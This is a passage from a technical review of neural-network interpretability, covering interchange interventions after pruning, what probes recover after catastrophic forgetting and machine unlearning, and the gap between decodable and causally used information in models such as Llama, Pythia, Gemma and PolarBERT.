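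### Damage to the classifier alone

Asiaee's experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, matches this case. The network has 512 units before its classifier, and the results are averages over ten training runs:

| Units retained | Accuracy | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 384 | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| 256 | 98.0% | 78.2% |

Removing these units only deletes weights from the classifier and adjusts its biases. The earlier layers can stay unchanged, and every retained unit keeps its old value on every image. Under the definition used throughout this report, with the cut just before the classifier, the damage is only to the readout. IIA still drops by almost 22 points from the original network's 100 per cent, although the pruned network classifies 98 per cent of digits correctly.

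A rough calculation shows how the design of the swap contributes to low agreement. When half the units are gone, a swap copies the values of about a quarter of the original network's 512 units from the source and leaves the rest at their base values. In the pruned network, about half the remaining units take source values and half keep base values. If units matter equally, the original should nearly always predict the base's digit, while the pruned network should predict each of the two digits about equally often. Two random images show the same digit about 10 per cent of the time, so the networks should agree on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent of swaps. With 256 units removed at random, Asiaee measured 55.4 per cent. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that low agreement here mostly reflects how much of the base's evidence was deleted. Choosing the units by their effect on the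 logits removes less of that evidence, so agreement is higher, at 78.2 per cent.

I think disagreement on these mixtures doesn't show that either network lost an algorithm, because a random half of the units does not stand for any variable and no image produces such a mixture. The result does show that a trained network can lose IIA through its readout alone, as the OR network did.

The gap between accuracy and agreement is even wider when units are replaced with functions of other units. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the layer before the classifier has 256 units. When 128 are kept and the rest are replaced with weighted sums, the IIA is 0.282. Asiaee also reports accuracies of 86 to 87 per cent for this kind of replacement with the same number of units kept. Both results very probably come from the same kind of network, although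 Asiaee does not say that they come from the same runs.

A pruned network can have high accuracy with such low agreement. For example, a classifier might output yes when the sum of two units exceeds 1.5, where both units have the same value, 0 or 1, on every input. Removing the second unit and counting the first one twice changes no answers unless someone intervenes on only one of the units. An intervention could copy just the first unit from a source where both units are 1 into a base where both are 0. The original network would then compute 1 + 0 and output no, but the pruned network would compute 2 × 1 and output yes.

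In the general case, the error in the logits is W_S (φ(ã_K) − a_S(b)), where ã_K are the retained units after the swap and φ is now the fitted function that predicts the removed units. On ordinary inputs, φ predicts well and the error is small. After a swap, φ's prediction changes with the mixed values, while the removed units in the original network stay at their base values, so the error can grow. Constants avoid this problem, and the same convolutional network at half width has an IIA of 0.584 with them. The choice of units for the weighted sum made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, closely correlated units gave 0.264 and randomly chosen ones gave 0.266.

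The effect did not hold on MNIST with only 64 units retained, where weighted sums raised IIA by about 5 points and accuracy by about 6 compared with constants. With so few units left, constants were presumably such poor substitutes that the weighted sums' better ordinary predictions outweighed their extra error under swaps. The two networks agreed more often on the top class, but their full probability distributions moved further apart.

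### What the earlier version of the pruning study claimed

An earlier version of Asiaee's paper covers only MNIST and a small Boolean task, and it has no margin bound. It describes the pruning score as a filter that takes little compute and whose best candidates tend to have high IIA, and it relies on swaps to check them. The bound in the later version partly links the score to IIA by relating changes in the logits to agreement after swaps.

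The later version is also more cautious, calling its score's advantage over pruning by variance alone small. The earlier version says that the score finds more faithful networks, but the differences in IIA in its own MNIST tests were less than one point and not statistically significant. Both versions score units separately, which treats the effects of removing them as additive. Asiaee checked this on the convolutional network and found substantial interactions between units. Recalculating the scores halfway through the pruning raised IIA from 0.584 to 0.614.

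One difference that did hold up is that pruning by variance depends on the scale of the units, while pruning by Asiaee's score does not. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's computation unchanged. But when units were rescaled by factors between 0.01 and 100, pruning by variance selected different units, and IIA with 256 units retained fell from 0.776 to 0.592. Asiaee's score selected the same units as before, and IIA stayed at 0.781. So some of the apparent fragility of structure after pruning may come from the pruning rule's dependence on an arbitrary choice of scale.

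### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken a network that follows a known algorithm, damaged only its classifier, and measured IIA against that algorithm before and after. Asiaee's experiments come closest. They intervene just before the classifier, but they compare two networks and swap arbitrary groups of units.

If the swaps come before the classifier and the representation is unchanged, restoring the original classifier must restore the original IIA exactly. The open questions are how far IIA falls under realistic kinds of damage, and whether a limited refit can recover it when the original classifier is lost.

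*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes swaps in a model that chooses between four emotions. The swapped component lay outside the directions that the model's readout uses. After a swap at layer 24, the logit for the source's emotion rose by 0.31 relative to the other three, compared with a random control. This increase was usually too small to change which emotion ranked first. IIA would count most of these swaps as failures, so a study of readout damage should record the logits as well as the chosen answer.

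In *Wrong Before Right*, the effect of structural damage also depended on how the model was asked for an answer. The same damage affected free text much more than a choice between candidate meanings. Free generation failed abruptly, with up to 99 per cent of answers flipping, while the choices got worse gradually. The experiment did not measure IIA, so it cannot show that the variables survived. But a study that scored its swaps only through free text could find almost no agreement at a level of damage where another readout still works.

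## Information left in representations after outputs fail

Most comparisons of outputs with representations come from networks that have forgotten something. In catastrophic forgetting, a network learns one task, trains on another, and loses much of its accuracy on the first. Machine unlearning deliberately causes a similar loss, for instance to remove one class from an image classifier. In both cases, researchers can freeze the network, train a probe on its representations, and check whether the probe is more accurate than the network's outputs. It usually is, but how much this shows depends on how accurate the probe would have been if the network had never learned the task.

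### Early evidence from forgetting

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five. They trained three kinds of image classifier on the first task and then on the second. Each classifier had shared layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Afterwards they trained a linear model to recognise the first task's classes from the network's internal activations. As a control, they did the same with an untrained network.

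| First-task accuracy | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network before the second task | 0.869 | 0.771 | 0.797 |
| Network after the second task | 0.475 | 0.592 | 0.588 |
| Linear model on activations after the second task | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.790 |
| Linear model on activations of an untrained network | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.543 |

The linear model recovered 83 per cent of the lost accuracy in DenseNet and over 90 per cent in the other two networks. The untrained networks scored low, so chance separability can't be the main explanation. But the networks may have learned features from the second task that happen to suit the first, since both tasks consist of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

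The location of the damage is less clear. Training on the second task did not change the first task's head, so if we divide the network into representation and readout just before the head, all the damage is in the representation. The linear model succeeded partly because it could use activations from every stage of the network, and it relied more on those from earlier stages after the network had forgotten the first task.

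If we treat the readout as starting at an earlier layer, much of the same damage counts as readout damage. Ramasesh and colleagues restored the highest shared layers to their weights from before the second task and left the lower layers as they were after it. First-task accuracy rose considerably, and by more than when they restored the lowest layers instead. This is the test described earlier, in which later layers are replaced with their pre-damage versions. It is better evidence than the linear model because it involves no new training.

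Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned the comparison into a definition. They imagine that further training merely shuffles the order of the features that enter the heads. Every old head would then fail, although the features are as useful as before. So they define representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy of the best linear classifier:

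T(W_a h_a) − T(W_b h_b).

Here h_a and h_b are the representations of the old task's inputs before and after the later training, W_a and W_b are the best linear classifiers for h_a and h_b, respectively, and T is test accuracy. Shuffling the features gives a drop of zero.

In one experiment, a network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced its output accuracy on ImageNet but reduced the probe's accuracy much less. Wider and deeper networks also forgot less as measured by the probe, a difference that was hard to see from output accuracy.

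### What the probe would have scored anyway

A small drop in probe accuracy can still be most of what the network learned. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raised this objection. One way to write their comparison is

share of the gain lost = (P_learned − P_now) / (P_learned − P_before),

where P_before, P_learned and P_now are the probe's accuracies before the network trained on the task, just afterwards, and at the end. Suppose they are 50, 60 and 51 per cent. By the previous definition, the representation has forgotten only 9 points. But training on the task added only 10, so 90 per cent of the gain has gone. Hess and colleagues found that forgetting measured in this relative way tends to be as catastrophic in the representation as at the output.

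In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and probed it for the task 5 classes throughout training. After training moved on to later tasks, the probe's accuracy, averaged over five runs, quickly fell back to its level before task 5.

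Even the accuracy measured before training on a task is an imperfect baseline. Hess and colleagues also describe knowledge accumulation, in which a network's features become more generally useful as it learns more tasks. After task 10, a network may therefore separate the classes of task 5 better than it did before training on task 5, even if it has kept nothing from that task. The problem is worst for the first task in a sequence, where the baseline is measured on an untrained network.

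Measuring what a network retains of a task after its outputs fail requires a never-learned baseline, which is a second network given the same training except for that task. If a probe scores 70 per cent on the first network and 65 per cent on the second, only the 5-point difference is evidence that the first network retained anything from the task. The second network reaches 65 per cent with features learned from other data.

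### A new classifier for a forgotten task

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with no measures against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. They then froze the rest of the network and trained a new linear classifier on the first task's images. Accuracy rose to 0.415, 75.7 per cent of the original score. They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access, concentrated at the readout.

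Part of the recovery probably occurred simply because the new classifier had fewer classes to choose from. Random guessing among ten classes would be right a tenth of the time, so a score of exactly zero suggests that all ten tasks shared one output layer and that the network now always chose a class from a later task. The new classifier was trained only on the first task's images, so it could choose only among that task's ten classes. The old classifier might also have scored well above zero if restricted to the same ten outputs, and testing this would require no retraining.

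The original accuracy is also uncertain, since Trivedi and Melwani give it as 0.548 in one table and 0.630 in another. Against the higher figure, the recovery is 66 per cent. A linear probe on the last layer of the same frozen network scored 0.468, although it should be nearly equivalent to a new linear classifier. The 5-point gap between the two gives some idea of how much these scores depend on how one trains the readout.

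They also probed each of the network's four blocks for the first task's classes:

| Block | Right after the first task | After all ten tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 |

The stability of the first three blocks is weaker evidence that knowledge survived than it appears. A probe on block 1 scored 0.645 when the whole network scored 0.548, so the probe measured how well a linear classifier can use low-level image features, not what the network could do. A network could learn those features from nearly any photographs. Only block 4 shows a clear change, a drop from 0.616 to 0.468, and the missing baseline matters most there. That drop would be 47 per cent of what the first task had added if a network trained on the other nine tasks alone scored 0.30 at block 4, and 89 per cent if it scored 0.45.

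Two further pieces of evidence add little. First, copies of the network saved earlier in training still solve their tasks, but they would do so whatever happened to the network in later training. Second, Trivedi and Melwani measure how much of the final activations lies in the directions that mattered most after the first task. The top 5 directions hold 5.4 per cent of the activations' squared length and the top 300 hold 58.3 per cent, which they take as a sign that the surviving information is spread over many dimensions. But the share has to rise as directions are added, and if the layer has 512 units, as is usual for ResNet-18, 300 random directions would hold 58.6 per cent (300/512) on average.

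In the experiment, a linear classifier relearned much of the first task from the final features. It is unclear how much of that came from having learned the task before, because the experiment was run only once and had no baseline network that was never trained on that task.

### Translating new representations into old ones

A newly trained classifier can succeed by using features unrelated to the old ones. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used a test that depends more on how the old representations were arranged. They trained a linear probe on a task's representations just after the network had learned it, then froze the probe. After the network had learned further tasks, they used the old task's training images to fit a linear map from the new representations back to the old ones, h_old ≈ W h_new + b. They then applied the old probe to the mapped representations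 of test images.

The translation restored most of the probe's lost accuracy, but some loss remained for three of the four training strategies. A linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear readout, so the remaining loss means this particular readout could not recover everything. A simple non-linear translator brought no significant gains, which makes it less likely that a slightly more flexible map would have closed the gap.

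The exception was Learning without Forgetting, a strategy that trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs while it learns new tasks. With two tasks from CIFAR-10, there was almost nothing to recover, because the network's own first-task accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 90.8 per cent, compared with a fall from 93.3 to 66.9 under plain training. On a sequence of ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, the old probe did progressively worse on the untranslated representations under Learning without Forgetting, while its accuracy after translation stayed nearly constant. Translation also helped under the other strategies, but accuracy declined slightly under plain training and a replay-based strategy as more tasks intervened.

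Filus and colleagues also looked for finer losses with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one for each task and used its features to stand for visual concepts. Many previously active features became inactive after later training, and the linear translation reactivated a large part of them. For those that stayed inactive, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the new representation whether the feature would originally have been active.

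None of the features was completely lost by Filus and colleagues' definition, which requires an F1 score of exactly zero. A classifier scores above zero if it correctly detects the feature in even one image. The spread of scores is more useful than the count of lost features, since some features remained easy to predict while others had degraded badly. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that features with very low scores may be only marginally recoverable, and that a feature no linear readout can use is in practice forgotten. They do not compare these scores with those from a network that never learned the task, so part of the predictability may again come from features that any similar training would produce.

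### Unlearning with a never-learned baseline

The ideal outcome of unlearning is a network trained without the data in question, which gives unlearning research a built-in baseline. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used seven published methods to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze the layers before the classifier in each resulting network and trained a linear probe on all ten classes with the original labels.

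The table omits two methods that badly damaged the network's performance on the other nine classes. The fourth column rescales each probe score so that the retrained network is at 0 per cent and the original is at 100 per cent. The last column gives the similarity to retrained networks, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks position the same images relative to one another. A CKA of 1 means the two arrangements are identical up to rotation and scale.

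| Network | Output accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on it | Position between retrained and original | CKA with retrained networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 2% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 47% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 47% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 56% | 0.09 |
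| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 72% | 0.63 |

The second row is the most useful because it gives a baseline. A probe recognises the class 45 per cent of the time even though the network never trained on it, while a random guess among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time. SCRUB's 46 per cent is therefore no sign of a remnant, though it would look like a substantial one if compared only with chance. The baseline partly reflects other data, because Yong and colleagues started these networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.

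The last four methods are clearly above the baseline. If unlearning only lowered the removed class's logit until the network never chose that class, it would damage only the readout, and probe accuracy would stay at 98.2 per cent. The four methods score below that, so they also changed the representation, but they left between about half and three quarters of the excess over retraining. This is good evidence that a network with zero output accuracy on the removed class can still contain recoverable information from its original training, although the probe results cover only one architecture and one dataset.

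The linear probe and CKA disagree about which method comes closest to retraining. SCRUB is the closest match on the probe, and POUR-P is the furthest. POUR-P is among the closest on CKA, while SCRUB is less like a retrained network than the original network is. The probe measures how well a linear classifier separates one class, whereas CKA compares the overall arrangement of the representation, and either can change with little or no change in the other. A claim that a representation has forgotten a class therefore needs to specify both the layer and the measure.

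Yong and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If the head is a matrix W and z is a vector for which Wz = 0, then adding z to the representation of every image in the removed class changes no output, because W(h + z) = Wh. A linear probe can still detect z and so separate the removed class from the others, even though the network never used z to classify anything.

Relearning speed gives a third ranking. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90 per cent. Retrained networks took 44 to 48 epochs when they reached 90 per cent. SSD took 25 to 35 and POUR-D took 15 or 16, which fits their higher probe scores. But Amnesiac, which had a higher probe score than either, never reached 90 per cent. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5 epochs, but its accuracy on the other nine classes was then 0 per cent. A network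 that labelled every image as the removed class would give the same result, so SCRUB's speed is not evidence that it had kept any information about that class.

### Readouts that miss usable information

A readout can also fail to use good features in a network that has not undergone forgetting or unlearning. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier that relies on the background can do well on most images but fail on a waterbird in a forest. The researchers froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer on a small set in which the background did not predict the bird. Accuracy on the unusual combinations of bird and background rose to about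 the level of methods designed for the problem.

So the representation already contained enough information to classify the birds, but the old last layer gave too much weight to the background. That information may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds. The never-learned baseline here would be the same last-layer training applied to the ImageNet network before any training on this dataset.

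*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the problem in vision-language models, which use a language model to answer questions about an image processed by a visual encoder. On tasks such as judging depth or matching points between images, the complete models did much worse than a direct readout of their own encoders, and sometimes barely better than chance. The visual information remained accessible through the model's layers, and the paper identifies the language model's failure to use it as the main cause of the poor performance.

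When the network is divided after the encoder, the readout in this case is an entire language model with billions of weights, so the diagnosis is less specific than it would be for a single linear layer. The fault is somewhere after the encoder, but the language model may never extract the depth information, or it may extract it and fail to turn it into an answer.

### Fast changes in output and slow changes in representation

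The experiments so far compare a few points in time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process in small transformers and tested whether the networks still used the information that remained.

The researchers generated text from an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, down to the visible tokens. Each symbol has several possible expansions, which act as synonyms. After a transformer had learned the grammar, the researchers fine-tuned it on text that used only some of these expansions, for example three of six. They left the other expansions, the deleted rules, out of the text but never explicitly penalised them.

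The transformer soon stopped producing the deleted synonyms, whose share of its output fell from about a half to nearly zero. To check the representation, the researchers replaced one expansion in the context with a deleted synonym and measured how similar the final-layer vector remained. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the outputs had changed. It fell only after orders of magnitude more training, towards the level expected when the underlying symbol itself is different. The similarity would be at that level if the network no longer recognised the synonym.

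Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model still used the deleted rules. They gave it contexts built from those rules and measured how well it predicted a continuation that followed the retained rules. Its predictions stayed near the best possible for a long time and got worse at about the same point as the vector similarity fell. Until then, the model's later layers were still using the deleted rules to interpret the context, which the probe results above do not establish.

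The two timescales respond differently to the learning rate η, and a short calculation explains why. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly η per step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. The time needed to cover a fixed distance d is therefore

t ≈ d/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² for random drift.

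Luo and colleagues found that the learning rate affects outputs and representations differently. By their account, a learning rate ten times smaller delays the change in outputs tenfold and the decay of the representations a hundredfold. They also altered the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already unlikely enough. The representations decayed just as before, which supports random drift as the cause. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could prevent the decay, while weight decay could speed it up.

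The same order of events appeared in a transformer that learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It stopped generating French long before step 100, and its representations of French changed only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French data returned before the representations changed, but relearned it much more slowly if the data returned afterwards. Two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation only in some cases.

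The output curve measures production of the deleted rules, while the representation curve measures understanding of them in context. People who stop speaking a language often still understand it, and we don't usually call that a failure to read out a single stored ability. Stopping production was also the correct response to the new training data. The study is therefore strong evidence that comprehension outlasts production under this kind of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the production ability itself survived and only its readout changed. The best evidence that it survived is the rapid recovery of French.

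### What a swap would add

Probes, new classifiers and translations all show that a representation contains recoverable information. To show that a causal variable survived, an experimenter has to change the variable's value inside the network and get the result the algorithm predicts, using a refitted readout if the old one is broken.

Most of the studies above offer no such prediction to test. An image classifier's task specifies a label for each image but no intermediate steps, so a researcher would first have to propose an algorithm with named variables. The task itself provides only one variable, the class, and swapping all the class information just before the head would simply make the network output its answer for the source image, as swapping the whole representation does.

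The artificial grammar is better suited to this because its hidden symbols are known intermediate variables, and the grammar determines how each one affects the next token. Suppose the model has stopped producing the deleted rules but has not yet lost its representation of them. An experimenter could take the internal state for a symbol written with a deleted rule and insert it into a run where a retained rule expresses a different symbol. If the next-token predictions changed as the grammar requires, the state would still encode the symbol in a form that later layers use. Luo and colleagues' context test already makes this likely, but it changes the input text and so cannot show which internal state is responsible.

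## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

A probe can find a variable in a vector that the rest of the network ignores. A network can also use a variable differently from the algorithm that someone has proposed for it. To say that a variable is "in" a representation could therefore mean any of four things:

1. A probe of a stated kind can decode the variable from h(x) on new inputs.
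2. Changing the variable's value in h(x), and nothing else, changes some output of the network.
3. The change alters the particular output under study.
4. The change alters that output in the way the algorithm predicts.

The XOR-AND task gives a case of each property without the next. In every row below, the representation holds p and q correctly, the variable in question is p, and the output under study is y:

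| What the network computes from p and q | p is decodable | p affects some output | p affects y | p affects y as the algorithm says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = q, with no other output | yes | no | no | no |
| y = q, with a second output equal to p | yes | yes | no | no |
| y = p OR q | yes | yes | yes | no |
| y = p AND q | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second property must be limited to readouts that the network has. A probe is itself a readout, so if we counted every readout that someone could attach, any decodable variable would automatically affect an output.

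A given probe can also fail to decode information that affects an output. Suppose a layer holds the raw inputs x₁ and x₂, and a later non-linear layer computes p from them. A linear probe on the earlier layer can get p right on at most three of the four input combinations, even though the network later uses p on all four.

### Swaps that miss the variable

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stores the task. Each prompt contained five worked examples of one of eight simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it or giving its length, followed by a new word. A probe that assigned each vector to the task with the nearest average vector was 100 per cent accurate at the last token of the examples.

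They then replaced the vector at that token with an average over ten prompts for a different task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of its 28 layers they changed, nor did it switch when they replaced the vector at the first token of the new query. Setting the last example token's vector to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent.

A model can use information even when swapping one copy of it doesn't change the output. For example, a network could store three copies of p and go by the majority. A probe can decode p from each copy, but swapping one copy never changes the answer, because the other two still form a majority. Swapping all three has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

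Something similar happened in Llama. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the layer 8 vectors at all the example answers together, the model capitalised the new word, instead of repeating it, in 94 per cent of 50 trials. The rate was 96 per cent when they replaced the vectors at all the example tokens, and 0 per cent when they replaced only those at the example inputs. So a swap may fail only because the experimenter changed too few places.

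But the 96 per cent comes from one especially favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7 per cent, and 40 of the pairs were below 10 per cent. There was no transfer even between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop at the end. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the form of the answer, not the abstract task. If so, most of the failed swaps had the wrong variable, and possibly the wrong site too. The perfect probe score would not have revealed this, since a probe could distinguish many of the tasks using only the capitals or digits in the example answers.

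### Directions that a probe reads and the model ignores

Another way to miss a variable is to change the vector in the wrong direction. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed this through training in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints and on four kinds of task. The study tracked three quantities:

- **How well a probe reads the answer.** The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. It was at least 0.99 at every size after only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.
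- **How well the model's own output scores separate right from wrong answers.** This developed much later. In the largest model, AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.
- **What happens when the experimenter pushes the vector along the probe's direction.** In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within the range expected from random directions of the same length.

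Of the other five combinations, four had effects in the wrong direction early in training, and one had a positive effect 2.49 standard deviations above the random average. If the effects were normally distributed, about two of 48 results would fall outside the range by chance, so the one positive result means little.

The internal representations never reliably became causal, even at the final checkpoint, although the paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about when control would emerge, and the results for both were indeterminate.

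The results don't show that the models ignored the variable, either. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own output scores had an AUROC of 0.968, so information about the answer was reaching the output by some route. The pushes tested only one direction at one site, and the model most likely used another direction or position. The standard push may also have been too short, because it stayed at length 1 while the vectors' natural size along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times. However, Xun reports that stronger pushes within the tested range made no difference in these cases.

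*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features a probe reads with those the model uses. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They then ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

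Removing features then gave these results, with 16 features in each set:

| Features removed | Share of answers that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| High on both rankings | 13.0% |
| High on the probe's ranking only | 6.1% |
| Random | 1.0% |
| Chosen by how much they actually contribute to the probe's score | 17.6% |

The gap between the top two rows exists partly because the researchers chose features for the top row that the output was sensitive to, and excluded such features from the second row. The gap also narrowed to 12.2 versus 8.5 per cent when they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half.

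The last row complicates the claim in the paper's title. Ranking features by their alignment with the probe ignores how active they are, so a perfectly aligned feature ranks high even if it rarely fires. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, they found features that mattered more to the model than those in the top row, without using the model's output to choose them. The features this probe reads and those the model uses therefore overlap more than the probe's weights suggest.

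The flips are also an example of the third property without the fourth. On 800 statements, removing the features in the top row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. A model that follows the instruction to answer incorrectly should say "True" more often when its internal evidence for a statement's truth weakens, so these features seem to make the model more likely to say "True" instead of representing whether the statement is true.

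### What determines the size of an effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for how much a small push v to the vector h promotes a concept, measured by the total probability of words that express it. To a first approximation, the push changes the logits by δ = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. The softmax then changes each word's probability by

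Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (δᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ δⱼ).

Let rᵢ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up Δpᵢ over the concept's words gives the covariance of r and δ, weighted by p, which is a product of three factors:

SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. Capacity was high only within a small part of the space. In the four models Shafran and Geva tested, the later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions.

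The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is one half and about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's words over others. Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could make the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

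None of these factors includes a probe's accuracy, which helps to explain results like Xun's. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, the probes became 17 to 118 per cent better at steering the models and only 3 per cent worse at detecting the concepts.

The matrix J depends on every layer between h and the output, so replacing those layers changes how the same perturbation to the same vector h affects the output.

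### One variable and two output heads

PolarBERT, a transformer that processes events from the IceCube neutrino detector, provides an unusually clean example of this. IceCube, in the Antarctic ice, records the pulses of light that particles produce. PolarBERT condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers, and an output head predicts the particle's direction from this vector alone. Copies of the information elsewhere therefore cannot hide the effect of an intervention the way they did in Cheng and Zhang's experiment.

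In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. One of its latent variables was active on bright events with little noise. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after the researchers matched the events on brightness, pulse counts and direction.

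Setting this variable to zero changed the direction head's average error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated variables did. Replacing its values in noisy events with those typical of clean events made no difference either. By comparison, replacing the whole vector with its average moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees.

The researchers then froze PolarBERT and trained a second head to predict the direction head's error from the same vectors. Setting the same variable to zero now raised the predicted log error by 0.31, which multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. The contrast between the heads appeared with all four autoencoders they trained.

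The vectors were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the heads. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that "represented but not used" describes a relation between a representation and a particular head. They accept that the second head was bound to use brightness and noise, because it was trained on a task for which they are obviously useful, and they treat the result as a check that their method can detect an effect when there is one. The result is still enough to support their conclusion, because a variable went from unused to used without any change to the representation.

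Another variable affected the two heads differently. Its average activity rose with the brightness of the event, and setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. But raising it above its normal value also increased the error, so the direction head was not treating a higher value as a brighter event. The second head's predictions rose or fell steadily with the variable. If the direction head reads brightness from this variable in the proposed algorithm, the variable has the third property but lacks the fourth.

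Anyone who claims that the structure is in the representation, or that a variable survived as a cause, therefore has to specify for which readout. Some claims of loss don't require this. No readout can recover p from the x₁ network's stored values, so an experimenter can establish that p is lost without choosing a readout.

Information about a variable is also easier to lose when the current readout ignores that variable. When researchers fine-tuned PolarBERT to predict an event's direction, the share of variation in the event's total light that a linear probe could explain fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent. The loss was small, but nothing in the fine-tuning objective would have prevented a larger one.

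### Whether a representation needs a user

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether carrying information about something is enough to represent it. Rosa Cao's *What are representations for?* (2022) distinguishes several notions of representation. One, which she associates with neuroscience, identifies patterns of activity by how they vary with something of interest. Another, which she associates with philosophy and psychology, requires a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Activity from which a variable can be decoded meets the first standard even if the network does not use that information, but it meets the second only if it has such a role.

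Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the second kind of standard into tests. She divides a system into an upstream and a downstream part, like h and g here. A set of vectors represents a property if it meets the three criteria that Geiger and colleagues also use, which she makes testable as follows:

- **Information.** A probe can predict the property on new inputs.
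- **Use.** Removing the information makes the output worse in an expected way. For example, if a model no longer has information about whether a subject is singular, it should find "is" and "are" about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count.
- **Misrepresentation.** A vector can be wrong about the property. It is wrong on a given input if moving it towards the true value improves the output.

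Since no one knows exactly how the downstream part decodes the vector, Harding uses probes as stand-ins. An intervention has to change what every plausible probe for the property predicts, while barely changing what probes for other properties predict.

The third test can distinguish between networks A and B in the pairs task. Both get the input (1, 0, 1, 0) wrong. Correcting h₃ to 1 in A changes its answer to yes, so A misrepresented the second pair. In B, h₃ is already correct, so this step leaves the wrong answer unchanged.

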